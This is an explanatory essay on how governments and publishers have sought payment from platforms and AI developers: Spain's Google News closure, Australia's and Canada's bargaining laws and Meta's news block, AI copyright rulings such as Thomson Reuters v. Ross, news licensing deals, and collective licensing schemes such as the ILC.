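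Germany created a right to payment for news extracts in 2013. Google then stopped showing extracts from publishers that would not waive the fee. Axel Springer, the largest of them, gave in after about two weeks, when its traffic from Google's search engine had fallen by about 40%. Spain tried to prevent this in 2014 by making the fee unwaivable. Aggregators, sites that collect links to other sites' stories, would owe it even to publishers that wanted the links for free. Google closed Google News in Spain that December. The service carried no advertising there, so closing it cost Google little, and Google's main search engine still led readers to Spanish newspapers.

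*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, by Athey, Mobius and Pal, compared Google News users with similar people who had not used it, before and after the service closed in Spain. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news in total and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. They read less breaking news, less hard news and less about subjects that their favourite papers covered badly.

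Small publishers bore most of the loss, and an earlier version of *The Impact of Aggregators* found no significant change in large publishers' overall traffic. Readers can go straight to the site of a paper they already know, such as El País, but need something to lead them to a small paper they have never heard of.

Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do*, used different data, from 151 news sites in Spain, Germany, France and Italy. Daily visits to Spanish sites fell, and their VoxEU column reports that lower-ranked sites and those with few foreign visitors lost the most. Because the two research designs agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that the closure hurt small outlets. A study commissioned by Spanish publishers put the short-term cost at €10 million and the fall in small publishers' traffic at 14%, according to America Reads Spanish's *New study shows Spain's "Google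 tax" has been a disaster for publishers*.

The News Media Alliance, the American publishers' lobby, disagrees. Its *Google News Shutdown in Spain Was Not as Bad* points out that El País's monthly visitors rose from 8.5 million in October 2014 to 16.6 million in December 2015. But online readership was growing for other reasons, and figures for one of Spain's biggest papers can't show what happened to small ones. The lobby's better argument is that a reader who comes directly to a paper's site is worth more than one who arrives through Google. That would explain why large papers could favour a law that harmed their smaller competitors.

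The European Union gave press publishers in all its member states a right to payment in 2019. Spain adopted the rules in 2021 in a form that let each publisher negotiate for itself, and Google News reopened there in June 2022.

### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia used competition law. Under its News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, the treasurer could "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate with news businesses. If the talks failed, arbitrators would choose one side's final offer without altering it. If a publisher asked for A$10 million, the platform offered A$4 million and the arbitrators thought A$6 million was fair, they would have to choose A$4 million because it is closer. This gives each side a reason to make a moderate offer.

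Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, while Parliament was considering the News Media Bargaining Code. The government then agreed to take existing deals into account before designating a platform under the code. Facebook restored the news, and both Facebook and Google signed private contracts with publishers. The government never designated either company, so no arbitration took place.

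The deals with Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, brought publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year, according to Bucy (2026). Nobody used the process itself, so the payments show how much a credible threat can be worth. But the contracts were confidential, and the platforms chose their partners. Facebook refused to deal with the public broadcaster SBS and the non-profit site The Conversation. Publishers with annual revenue under A$150,000 could not use the code.

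In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with News Corp, Nine, Seven and Ten, while Google renewed many of its own, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. The government could have designated Meta under the code, but the code applied only to platforms that carried news, and Meta had already shown in Canada that it was prepared to stop carrying it.

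### Canada's fund

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023. It covers search engines and social networks with at least C$1 billion in annual revenue and 20 million Canadian users a month. They must bargain with news businesses. If there is no deal after 90 days, the two sides enter mediation for 120 days and then arbitration, in which a panel chooses between their final offers. A platform can be exempted if it makes enough fair deals on its own.

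Google and Meta both threatened to remove news from their services in Canada. *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah, 2025) describes how Google used the threat to win changes, including a limit on what it would owe and permission to deal with one collective instead of many publishers. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google about C$172 million a year. In November 2023 Google and the government agreed on C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. Google received a five-year exemption from compulsory bargaining in October 2024.

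A new non-profit body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money according to how many people each newsroom employs to produce original news. The rules limit the public broadcaster, the CBC, to 7% of the money and all other broadcasters to 30%, according to the *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025* (2025) from the CRTC, the national broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. In the first year the collective paid more than C$96 million to 459 businesses, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), and in January 2026 it received C$102 million for the second.

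Canadian publishers know in advance how the formula works, unlike Australian publishers under their private contracts. Some of the outlets that needed the money most still did not get it. The Reuters Institute's *How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025) reports that The Logic, a business site with 26 staff, received C$170,000. IndigiNews, an Indigenous outlet, got nothing because its share went to a former parent company. The Rover, in Montreal, did not meet the requirement to have two employees because it relied on freelancers.

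David Skok, who runs The Logic, thinks the law got money to publishers that the platforms had left out of their earlier, undisclosed deals. But some large publishers regretted losing those deals.

### What Meta's block did

Meta removed all news, Canadian and foreign, from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 9 August 2023. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group that was already collecting Canadian social media posts, compared the same weeks in 2023 and 2024.

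The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) found that engagement with Canadian news outlets (likes, comments and shares) fell by 85% on Facebook and Instagram and by 43% across all the social media it tracked. Of the 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting on any platform. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) estimates that engagement on Facebook alone fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones.

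Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The News Canadians Actually See*, compared the six months before the block with the six months after it. Engagement on all platforms fell by 89% in rural areas and mid-sized cities, but by 48% in large cities. Few outlets in small places had the staff to make videos for TikTok or YouTube instead.

These figures measure attention on social media, not income or website visits, and an outlet that stops posting has not necessarily closed. Some of the decline also had other causes, since three large owners of local papers went through debt restructuring, creditor protection or a sale at about the same time. Facebook was already sending publishers fewer readers before August 2023. The Tyee, a magazine in British Columbia, once got about a fifth of its traffic from Facebook and had lost nearly all of that Facebook traffic before the block began. The block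 therefore probably explains most of the sudden fall in engagement, but less of the financial damage.

The Observatory estimated that people saw about 11 million fewer news posts a day, though it relied on American ratios of views to engagement. It found no sign that people had turned to news outlets on other platforms. Only 22% of Canadians knew of the block in July 2024, and by 2026 only 41% of Facebook users did. Among those who knew in 2026, 45% said they had started going directly to news websites, but people often overstate such habits in surveys.

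Some news still got through in other forms. The number of screenshots of Canadian articles in political Facebook groups tripled within four months, and they attracted as much engagement as links had before. Screenshots bring publishers no visitors, and readers can't easily check them against the original. IndigiNews found that Meta would show its stories if it paid for them as advertisements. Although the law was meant to make platforms pay publishers, IndigiNews now spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on Meta's ads.

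It is less clear whether the news that remained was less accurate. Lavigne and colleagues examined political videos on YouTube and TikTok and found that influencers made claims without attribution in 76% of cases, compared with 31% for news organisations. But these figures do not show what replaced news on Facebook, and an unattributed claim can be true.

### Who can afford to leave

The results differed mostly because some services need news more than others. Suppose news earns a search engine C$300 million a year and a social network C$20 million, and the law would make each pay C$100 million a year. The search engine will pay, because it still gains C$200 million. The social network would lose C$80 million a year, so it stops carrying news. Publishers then get no fee from it and lose the readers it sent them, so they are worse off than if they had let it use their links for free.

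Meta's experience in Canada suggests that news was worth little to the company. A year after it blocked news there, 86% of Canadians still used Facebook or Instagram every month, and the political groups were as active as before. The Reuters Institute found that 25% of Canadians in its survey used Facebook for news in 2025, down slightly from 29% in 2023. Google could close its Spanish news service, which carried no advertising, but removing news from its search results would have worsened the product it makes its money from.

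Meta may also have been willing to lose some money in Canada to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. This motive is impossible to separate from the low value of news to its business, since either would lead it to stop carrying news there.

Canada's law did not force platforms to keep showing news, just as ASCAP's consent decree stopped ASCAP from refusing a station but did not force any station to play its songs. The law could determine how 459 businesses would divide the money, but only for the platform that stayed. Some experts whom Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah consulted proposed a "must-carry" rule, which would require platforms to keep showing news.

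### Charging platforms that drop the news

Australia has since tried to stop platforms from avoiding payment by dropping news. Its News Bargaining Incentive began on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025-26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. It covers search and social media companies with more than A$250 million in annual Australian digital advertising revenue. According to Stan (2026) in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, these four companies owe a charge whether or not they carry news, unless they sign deals with at least eight news businesses.

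Reports differ on the final rate of the charge. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) gives 2.5% of local advertising revenue, while IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* gives 2.75%. At 2.5%, a platform with A$1 billion in that revenue would owe A$25 million. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) describes a version announced in early August, under which the platform could offset the full charge by signing deals worth A$15 million. Each dollar paid to a small publisher would count as two. Unlike the charge, deals are also tax-deductible.

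This removes the advantage of dropping news, but it also weakens the link between paying for news and carrying it, since a platform could block every news story, pay the charge and comply fully. The law works better to fund journalism than to keep it in front of readers. According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), no single outlet can receive more than 25% of a platform's charge, a limit the government had cut to 17% and restored after Nine and News Corp objected.

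Canada may exempt Meta from its Online News Act. In January 2026 the government said it had "no intention" of changing the law, as Osman and Patriquin (2026) reported in *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*. In November the news site Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Meta and the government had been close to a deal before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption like Google's, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). The minister has declined to discuss the reported deal.

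For small outlets that relied on Facebook, the return of free links might be worth more than a fee that Meta will never pay. Geist (2026), in *Digital Trade Alignment*, calls the law a failure that the government should reverse. The media union Unifor, in *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), argues that a Meta deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. If Meta got such a deal, Google could ask for the same terms. A group of local television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, arguing that their news still appears on its platforms. The regulator had not ruled by late November.

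Google's payments run until 2029. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) predicts that by then Google will argue that links matter less, because its search engine increasingly answers questions with AI-written summaries. A Canadian parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the law for AI.

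## Lawsuits and licensing deals between AI developers and publishers, 2022 to 2026

Chatbots can answer people's questions directly, while search engines mostly send them to other sites. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, publishers, authors and record companies began suing AI developers for copying their work. Many also began licensing it to developers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by March 2026.

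### Training and retrieval

To train the large language model behind a chatbot, a developer copies an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts each next word well. The weights mostly capture patterns rather than whole documents, although a model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared often in the collection.

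Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. The system searches for relevant pages and copies their text into the model's input, and the model uses that text to write an answer, often with links. A chatbot whose training ended in January needs retrieval to answer a question about events in June.

The two uses affect a publisher's income differently. Suppose a chatbot draws on one newspaper for 50 million answers a year, and one in ten of the people asking would otherwise have visited the paper's site. If each visit earns 5 cents, the paper loses $250,000 a year, and a fee of half a cent an answer would make up for it. A fee for training is harder to calculate, because the developer copies the archive once and nobody can tell how much one article contributed to a later answer. A single archive is also a tiny part of what a large model learns from, so a developer that didn't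 fear a lawsuit would pay little for it.

A publisher can also block retrieval, at least by developers that respect its blocks, but it cannot easily remove its articles from a trained model. It may therefore sell access for retrieval and sue over past training. Selling training rights and suing over retrieval can also make sense, because the law on retrieval may be more favourable to publishers. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief in The New York Times's case against OpenAI, arguing that training was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

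Publishers often license a use to one company and sue another over the same use. News Corp and CNN, for example, object less to AI answers than to not being paid for them. News Corp licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in May 2024, and five months later two of its businesses sued the AI search company Perplexity for copying their articles. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 and signed a deal with Google that October.

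### What the courts have decided

| Case | Court and date | Result | Did lost training licences count as harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | California trial court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta | California trial court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use on the evidence presented | No |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Delaware trial court, February 2025; appeal, September 2026 | Not fair use | Yes at trial, and reportedly on appeal |
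| New York Times v. OpenAI | New York trial court | No fair use ruling by early November 2026 | Undecided |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | Mostly for Stability AI | The court did not reach the question |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | For GEMA | The ruling did not depend on it |

The two California judges ruled two days apart. Both found training highly transformative, meaning it gave the books a new purpose instead of replacing them. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, held that copyright did not entitle authors to a market in training licences even if one developed. Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, also refused to count lost licence fees, accepting the circularity objection that Texaco had raised in 1994.

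They disagreed about another kind of harm, market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones that copy nobody's sentences but compete with the originals for sales. Chhabria thought this would often make unlicensed training illegal, though the authors suing Meta had presented almost no evidence of it. Alsup had already rejected a similar argument from the authors suing Anthropic, reasoning that copyright law does not protect authors against competition. The US Copyright Office supported a broad version of the dilution theory in 2025. *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises the dispute. If other courts adopt the theory, developers could need licences even for models that never reproduce any of their training data.

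Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*, argue that courts should not presume such harm. They point out that Sousa and Valenti wrongly predicted ruin from the player piano and the video recorder, and that paperbacks and videotapes brought existing authors and studios new income. Slater used to run part of Google's public policy work, but the argument against presuming harm is sound. Their examples are less reassuring about individuals, because an industry can grow while some of its workers lose out, as radio's live musicians did. Videotape also gave studios a new way to sell their own films, whereas AI-written novels would bring existing authors no royalties.

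### The licence that Thomson Reuters refused

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, or short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence asked to license Westlaw's content for an AI search tool. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from another company, and the memos' writers based many of the questions in them on the headnotes.

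The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled against Ross in February 2025. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross had failed to show there was no potential market for licensing the headnotes as training data. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross argued on appeal that nobody else used headnotes to train AI. Thomson Reuters answered that Ross's payment to a third party, after it was refused a licence, showed that the material had a market value.

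The appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026, in the first American appellate decision on AI training. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026). Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross had access to about ten million court opinions that nobody owned and could have written its own questions from them.

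Accounts of the ruling differ on how much a licensing market mattered. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, attributes the finding of market harm to Ross's plan to replace Westlaw. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing." The court may well have relied on both. But Mills's title is too broad, because market harm is one of four factors and Ross was a direct competitor whose product wrote no text of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in chatbot cases to test the reasoning soon.

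Counting lost licence fees is also odd when the owner would not sell a licence. Mills reports that the court answered this partly by noting that Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search on the headnotes. That shows the headnotes were valuable for training, but not that Ross deprived Thomson Reuters of a fee. Thomson Reuters's refusal to license is an example of the danger to innovation that worries Wu most. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

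### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic open to liability for downloading more than seven million pirated copies of books. He let authors sue as a class over the piracy, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Mills reports that the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

The settlement came to roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 books, before legal fees. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a jury could have awarded anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Even a small chance of an award near the maximum was a strong reason to settle.

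The sum is a better guide to the cost of piracy than to the cost of training on unlicensed material, though Mills describes it as a benchmark for the latter. Alsup had already held that training was lawful, and that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under his ruling, a developer that did this would owe authors nothing beyond the price of the books. The settlement released claims over past copying, but gave Anthropic no licence for future books and no protection from claims about what its chatbot writes. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

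### The New York Times and OpenAI

The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, after talks about a licence failed. The news publishers in the combined New York case now claim infringement of 10.8 million works. Even at $750 each, damages would come to $8.1 billion if the court counted every work separately. The defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial that their training was fair use. The publishers oppose this, and Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports their complaint that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

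Unlike the two California judges, Stein sits in the Second Circuit, where the Texaco ruling is binding. He must therefore consider whether a market for training licences is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. As evidence of such a market, the publishers can point to the licences OpenAI has bought from other newspapers. Stein is also bound by the ruling that let Google scan books for search.

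Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed a brief in support of neither side, though he considers training highly transformative. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a broader market exists. It also argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. That argument is strong for billions of web pages with unknown owners, but much weaker for large news groups that have already signed contracts. The point about access is harder to answer, because a newspaper can sell a developer a clean, continuous feed of its articles whether or not the law requires permission to train on them.

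The publishers have gained evidence from OpenAI's own records. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from "largely substitutive" AI products, according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This is an executive's opinion, not a measurement of lost readers, but it will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its products don't compete with newspapers.

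On 1 September the Justice Department backed OpenAI, telling the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). The Times answered that the administration was siding with trillion-dollar companies against the creators whose work those companies had taken. Judge Stein need not follow the department's view.

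Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast on media and AI and tracks licensing deals, expects OpenAI to settle before it goes public. A settlement would leave the central question open for later entrants, as private settlements often have.

### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Britain has no exception as broad as American fair use, but its courts have yet to decide whether training an AI model there infringes copyright. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its other main copyright claim, holding that a model that does not store the photographs is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trademark finding about images that carried its watermark, and later got permission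 to appeal the copyright ruling.

A week after that judgment, a Munich court found that a model can contain copies. GEMA, a German society that licenses songs much as ASCAP does, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that both the stored text and the answers infringed copyright.

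The Munich judges also had to apply a European exception for text and data mining, the analysis of works by computer. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. The court held that the exception covers analysis but not a lasting copy inside a model, because such a copy reduces the owner's ability to earn money from the work.

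The opt-out largely avoids the American dispute about lost licence fees. Under the statute, commercial users need permission once an owner opts out, so the owner has something to sell. Jurcys and Fenwick report the criticism that the opt-out does little for individual creators, who are less able than large companies to monitor and enforce it. Retrieval raises separate questions, and in 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice to rule on a publisher's claim that Google's chatbot had reproduced its articles.

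### What the news deals contain

| Deal | Announced | Reported price | What the developer may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in software credits | Current and archived articles, to display in answers and improve products |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa; training |
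| News Corp and Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Articles in Meta's AI products |
| Reach and Amazon | 2026 | Depends on use | Articles for Amazon's Nova model and Alexa |
| CNN and Google | October 2026 | Undisclosed | "Expanded rights" across Google's AI products |

OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the publications covered, including The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and The Australian, and excludes News Corp's other businesses, such as its book publisher. The deal lets OpenAI display the articles in answers and use them "to enhance its products," which could include training. News Corp also promised to share journalistic expertise. The announcement does not state the deal's price or length, or mention exclusivity, links, credits or any release of legal claims.

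The $250 million price comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the payment included credits for OpenAI's software. Such credits cost the seller less than their face value. If a fifth of the payment were credits, and honouring them cost OpenAI 40 cents on the dollar, the deal would cost it $220 million.

In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly calls the licensing money "gravy" because the articles already exist and almost all of the fee is profit. The average of $50 million a year is small beside News Corp's annual revenue of more than $8 billion, but he thinks it could exceed the profits of most of the company's individual publications.

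The announcements seldom mention exclusivity, but news publishers seem to be licensing several developers at once. News Corp sold its articles to Meta after its deal with OpenAI, so OpenAI's rights were either not fully exclusive or no longer in force. CNN already had an arrangement with Meta when it signed with Google. The Brazilian newspaper Folha made deals with both Google and OpenAI in 2026. Aeolian, by contrast, tried to buy up the rights to piano rolls for itself.

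Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). Such a deal can combine compensation for past copying, permission for future use and a supply of new articles. Unless the parties publish separate prices, outsiders cannot tell how much of the payment was for training.

Google has avoided the word licence. Tobitt notes that it described its first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, as additions to existing commercial partnerships. Google argues that it needs no permission, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that description, since judges can treat licences as evidence of a licensing market. *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (Sicurella, 2026) reports that CNN's agreement is part of the same pilot programme, which had 400 publications by October 2026. CNN will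 receive money over several years, but neither company disclosed how much or which products would use its journalism.

One of the earliest deals had the clearest attribution terms. In December 2023, OpenAI announced an agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer and promised that ChatGPT's answers would name the source and link to the full article, even if it was behind a paywall. Links are easy for the developer to provide, but their value to the publisher depends on how many people click them. Kelly expects future deals to let publishers sell directly inside the answer. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can become a Yelp customer.

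### Limits on songs and films

Record companies have asked for more control over the technology than newspapers have. Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno, which generates songs from written descriptions, in November 2025. Suno agreed to replace its models in 2026 with ones built on licensed music. Only paying customers could download songs, up to a monthly limit, and Warner's artists could decide whether to let users imitate their voices.

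Universal's deal with Suno's rival Udio, announced a month earlier, was stricter. Users could make songs and play them on Udio's service but could not take them elsewhere. This stopped people from uploading the songs to Spotify, where they would have competed with Universal's recordings for listeners and royalties. The copying limit in digital audio tape recorders had a similar purpose, but Udio could enforce its rule more easily because the songs stayed on its own computers.

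In the main film deal, Disney agreed in December 2025 to a three-year licence that let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short clips with more than 200 Disney characters. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but dropped the investment when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

### How many deals there are

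In April 2026, Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies at about 280. They cite a February 2025 post by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, so the date of the count is unclear. Their definition includes music, film and books as well as news. Kelly's list, which concentrates on publishers but also includes Yelp, had 99 deals in September 2026. Its earliest deal is a $100 million agreement between Google and The New York Times.

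Google's 400 publications cannot be compared with either figure, because one contract can cover many titles. The newspaper group Gannett, for example, licensed USA Today and more than 200 local papers to Perplexity in a single deal. None of these totals includes contracts that both sides have kept secret.

Kelly also finds that the subject of the deals has changed. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while roughly 40% to 50% now emphasise it. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real change may be smaller than these figures suggest. But Tobitt also found that deals commonly let chatbots refer to articles when answering.

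The legal rulings probably contributed. After June 2025 a developer had less reason to pay for training on books or articles it had obtained lawfully, but nobody had won a comparable ruling on retrieval. Chatbots also began to search the web far more often, which made fresh articles more useful. Kelly rejects the explanation that developers have run out of training material, arguing that people keep recording more of the world. The law and the products were changing in the same months, and the available evidence can't separate these causes.

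### Which terms restrict the technology

Most of the money in the news deals pays for permission and does not limit what the developer can build. A flat annual fee does not even discourage use, because the developer pays the same amount however many answers draw on the newspaper. A fee based on use, like the one Amazon pays Reach, gives the developer a reason to use fewer articles or switch to free ones. If each article costs half a cent and a system reads ten for every answer, the articles add 5 cents to the cost of answering.

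The music deals restrict the products themselves. Suno had to retire its models and limit downloads, and Udio had to keep songs on its service. Disney excluded actors' faces and voices, which limited what Sora's users could make with Disney characters. The Anthropic settlement restricted the company's files but not its models. Promises of links and attribution change how an answer looks without changing the system that produces it.

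The Biltmore Agreement of 1933 delayed radio news bulletins until newspapers were on sale and banned advertising beside them. No announced news deal with an AI developer puts either restriction on a chatbot's answers. The nearest equivalent is in the Times's licence to Amazon, which lets Amazon display summaries and short excerpts but not whole articles. Publishers in 1933 were trying to keep radio from becoming a full news service, whereas publishers today mostly want readers to still have some reason to visit their sites, and want the developer to pay for those who don't.

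## Collective and statutory licensing for AI, 2024 to 2026

One-to-one deals leave most publishers out. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign about one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. John Boyden of RSL, a non-profit that licenses web content, says most publishers' pay from AI companies is "effectively zero," according to *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026).

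The cost of negotiating is part of the reason. Suppose a deal takes $5,000 of staff and lawyers' time on each side. Arranging a year's access to a local paper would then cost $10,000 in total, even if the access were worth only $2,000 to the developer. Publishers have tried to avoid this problem by acting together, and several governments have considered setting the terms themselves.

### Joint standards without joint prices

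In February 2026 the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR. More than 40 publishers joined on 12 October, including The New York Times, The Economist and Agence France-Presse. That took SPUR past 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Members pay all its costs.

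SPUR wants common technical rules for tracking how AI companies use articles, and a shared framework for licensing them. Its first product, the Content Telemetry Standard, is a format in which AI agents would record and report each use. A publisher paid by use, as Reach is by Amazon, needs a reliable count, but usually only the developer keeps count. If several developers adopted the format, publishers could at least compare their figures.

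SPUR does not sell licences, and its members make their own deals. Its largest members have little reason to want a joint price. The New York Times already has a licence with Amazon and is suing OpenAI, and a single tariff would have to suit both the Times and a regional paper. But the members do share an interest in who writes the rules. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, a Times executive, wants protections "not unilaterally set by tech platforms" (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). By staying out of pricing, SPUR also avoids the hardest questions in competition law.

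### What competition law allows

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they use, because AI systems need a continuing supply of good human work. That is true of publishers as a group, but losing any one newspaper would barely affect a chatbot. Publishers could cut off the supply only by refusing together, and that is the kind of agreement that worried the newspapers' lawyer at the Biltmore in 1933.

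American courts generally treat a price agreement between competitors as illegal whatever the reason for it. But in 1979, in a case brought by CBS, the Supreme Court held that the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI were not automatically illegal price-fixing. The licences gave immediate access to a whole catalogue, which no single songwriter could offer, and songwriters could still license their own songs directly. Judges must therefore weigh the benefits of a blanket licence against its harm to competition. Publishers who merely agreed what to charge OpenAI, and then each sold their own articles, could not use that defence.

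Publishers have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption, and the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let them bargain jointly with the largest platforms. The Senate's judiciary committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither became law. Canada and Australia granted exemptions in their news-payment laws for bargaining with search engines and social networks. In its 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said that Justice Department guidance on competition law would help, and recommended giving voluntary licensing time to develop before the government stepped in.

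A trade body can also write a contract and let each member decide whether to sign. The News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, has done this with two AI companies, ProRata and Bria. Digiday reports that the Bria template pays publishers according to how often their work is used to produce an answer. Opt-in contracts like these save publishers most of the expense of negotiating, but give them no power to hold out together.

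Denmark has taken collective bargaining furthest. Almost its whole news industry, including the public broadcaster, bargains through one body, the DPCMO. The DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over the snippets they display, though it still disputes the price with Google. It has no deal with most of the major AI developers. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI did not dispute training on Danish articles but would not pay for it. In February 2026 the DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn. By bargaining together, Danish publishers have prevented OpenAI from signing the biggest of them and ignoring the rest, but so far none of them has received money from OpenAI.

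### How one collective scheme divides the money

The most developed scheme that operates across borders began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective. It relaunched in November 2026 as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with more than 3,000 media brands and Yahoo Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, as its first commercial licensee, according to Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. It works like this:

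1. A publisher joins free of charge by posting a file of licence terms on its website and choosing to opt in to the collective. It can leave at any time, keep particular articles out, decline a particular licensee, and still sell its work directly.
2. The collective negotiates one blanket licence with an AI company, covering everything its members have left in.
3. The company pays a share of its revenue. Yahoo's rate is secret.
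4. The collective tracks how the company uses each publisher's work and can audit the records.
5. It divides the money by type of use. Showing detailed election results and crediting the source earns more than checking a fact, as Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, notes.
6. It deducts its running costs, as ASCAP does, and pays the publishers.

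Suppose an AI search engine earns $20 million and pays 20% of it, or $4 million, to a collective. The collective keeps $400,000 and divides the rest among its members by points, giving one point for checking a fact and three for a credited display. Members collect 50 million points in total. A magazine with 100,000 checks and 50,000 displays has 250,000 points, or 0.5% of the total, and receives $18,000. A local site with 2,000 checks receives $144, which takes it almost no effort to earn but isn't enough to pay a reporter.

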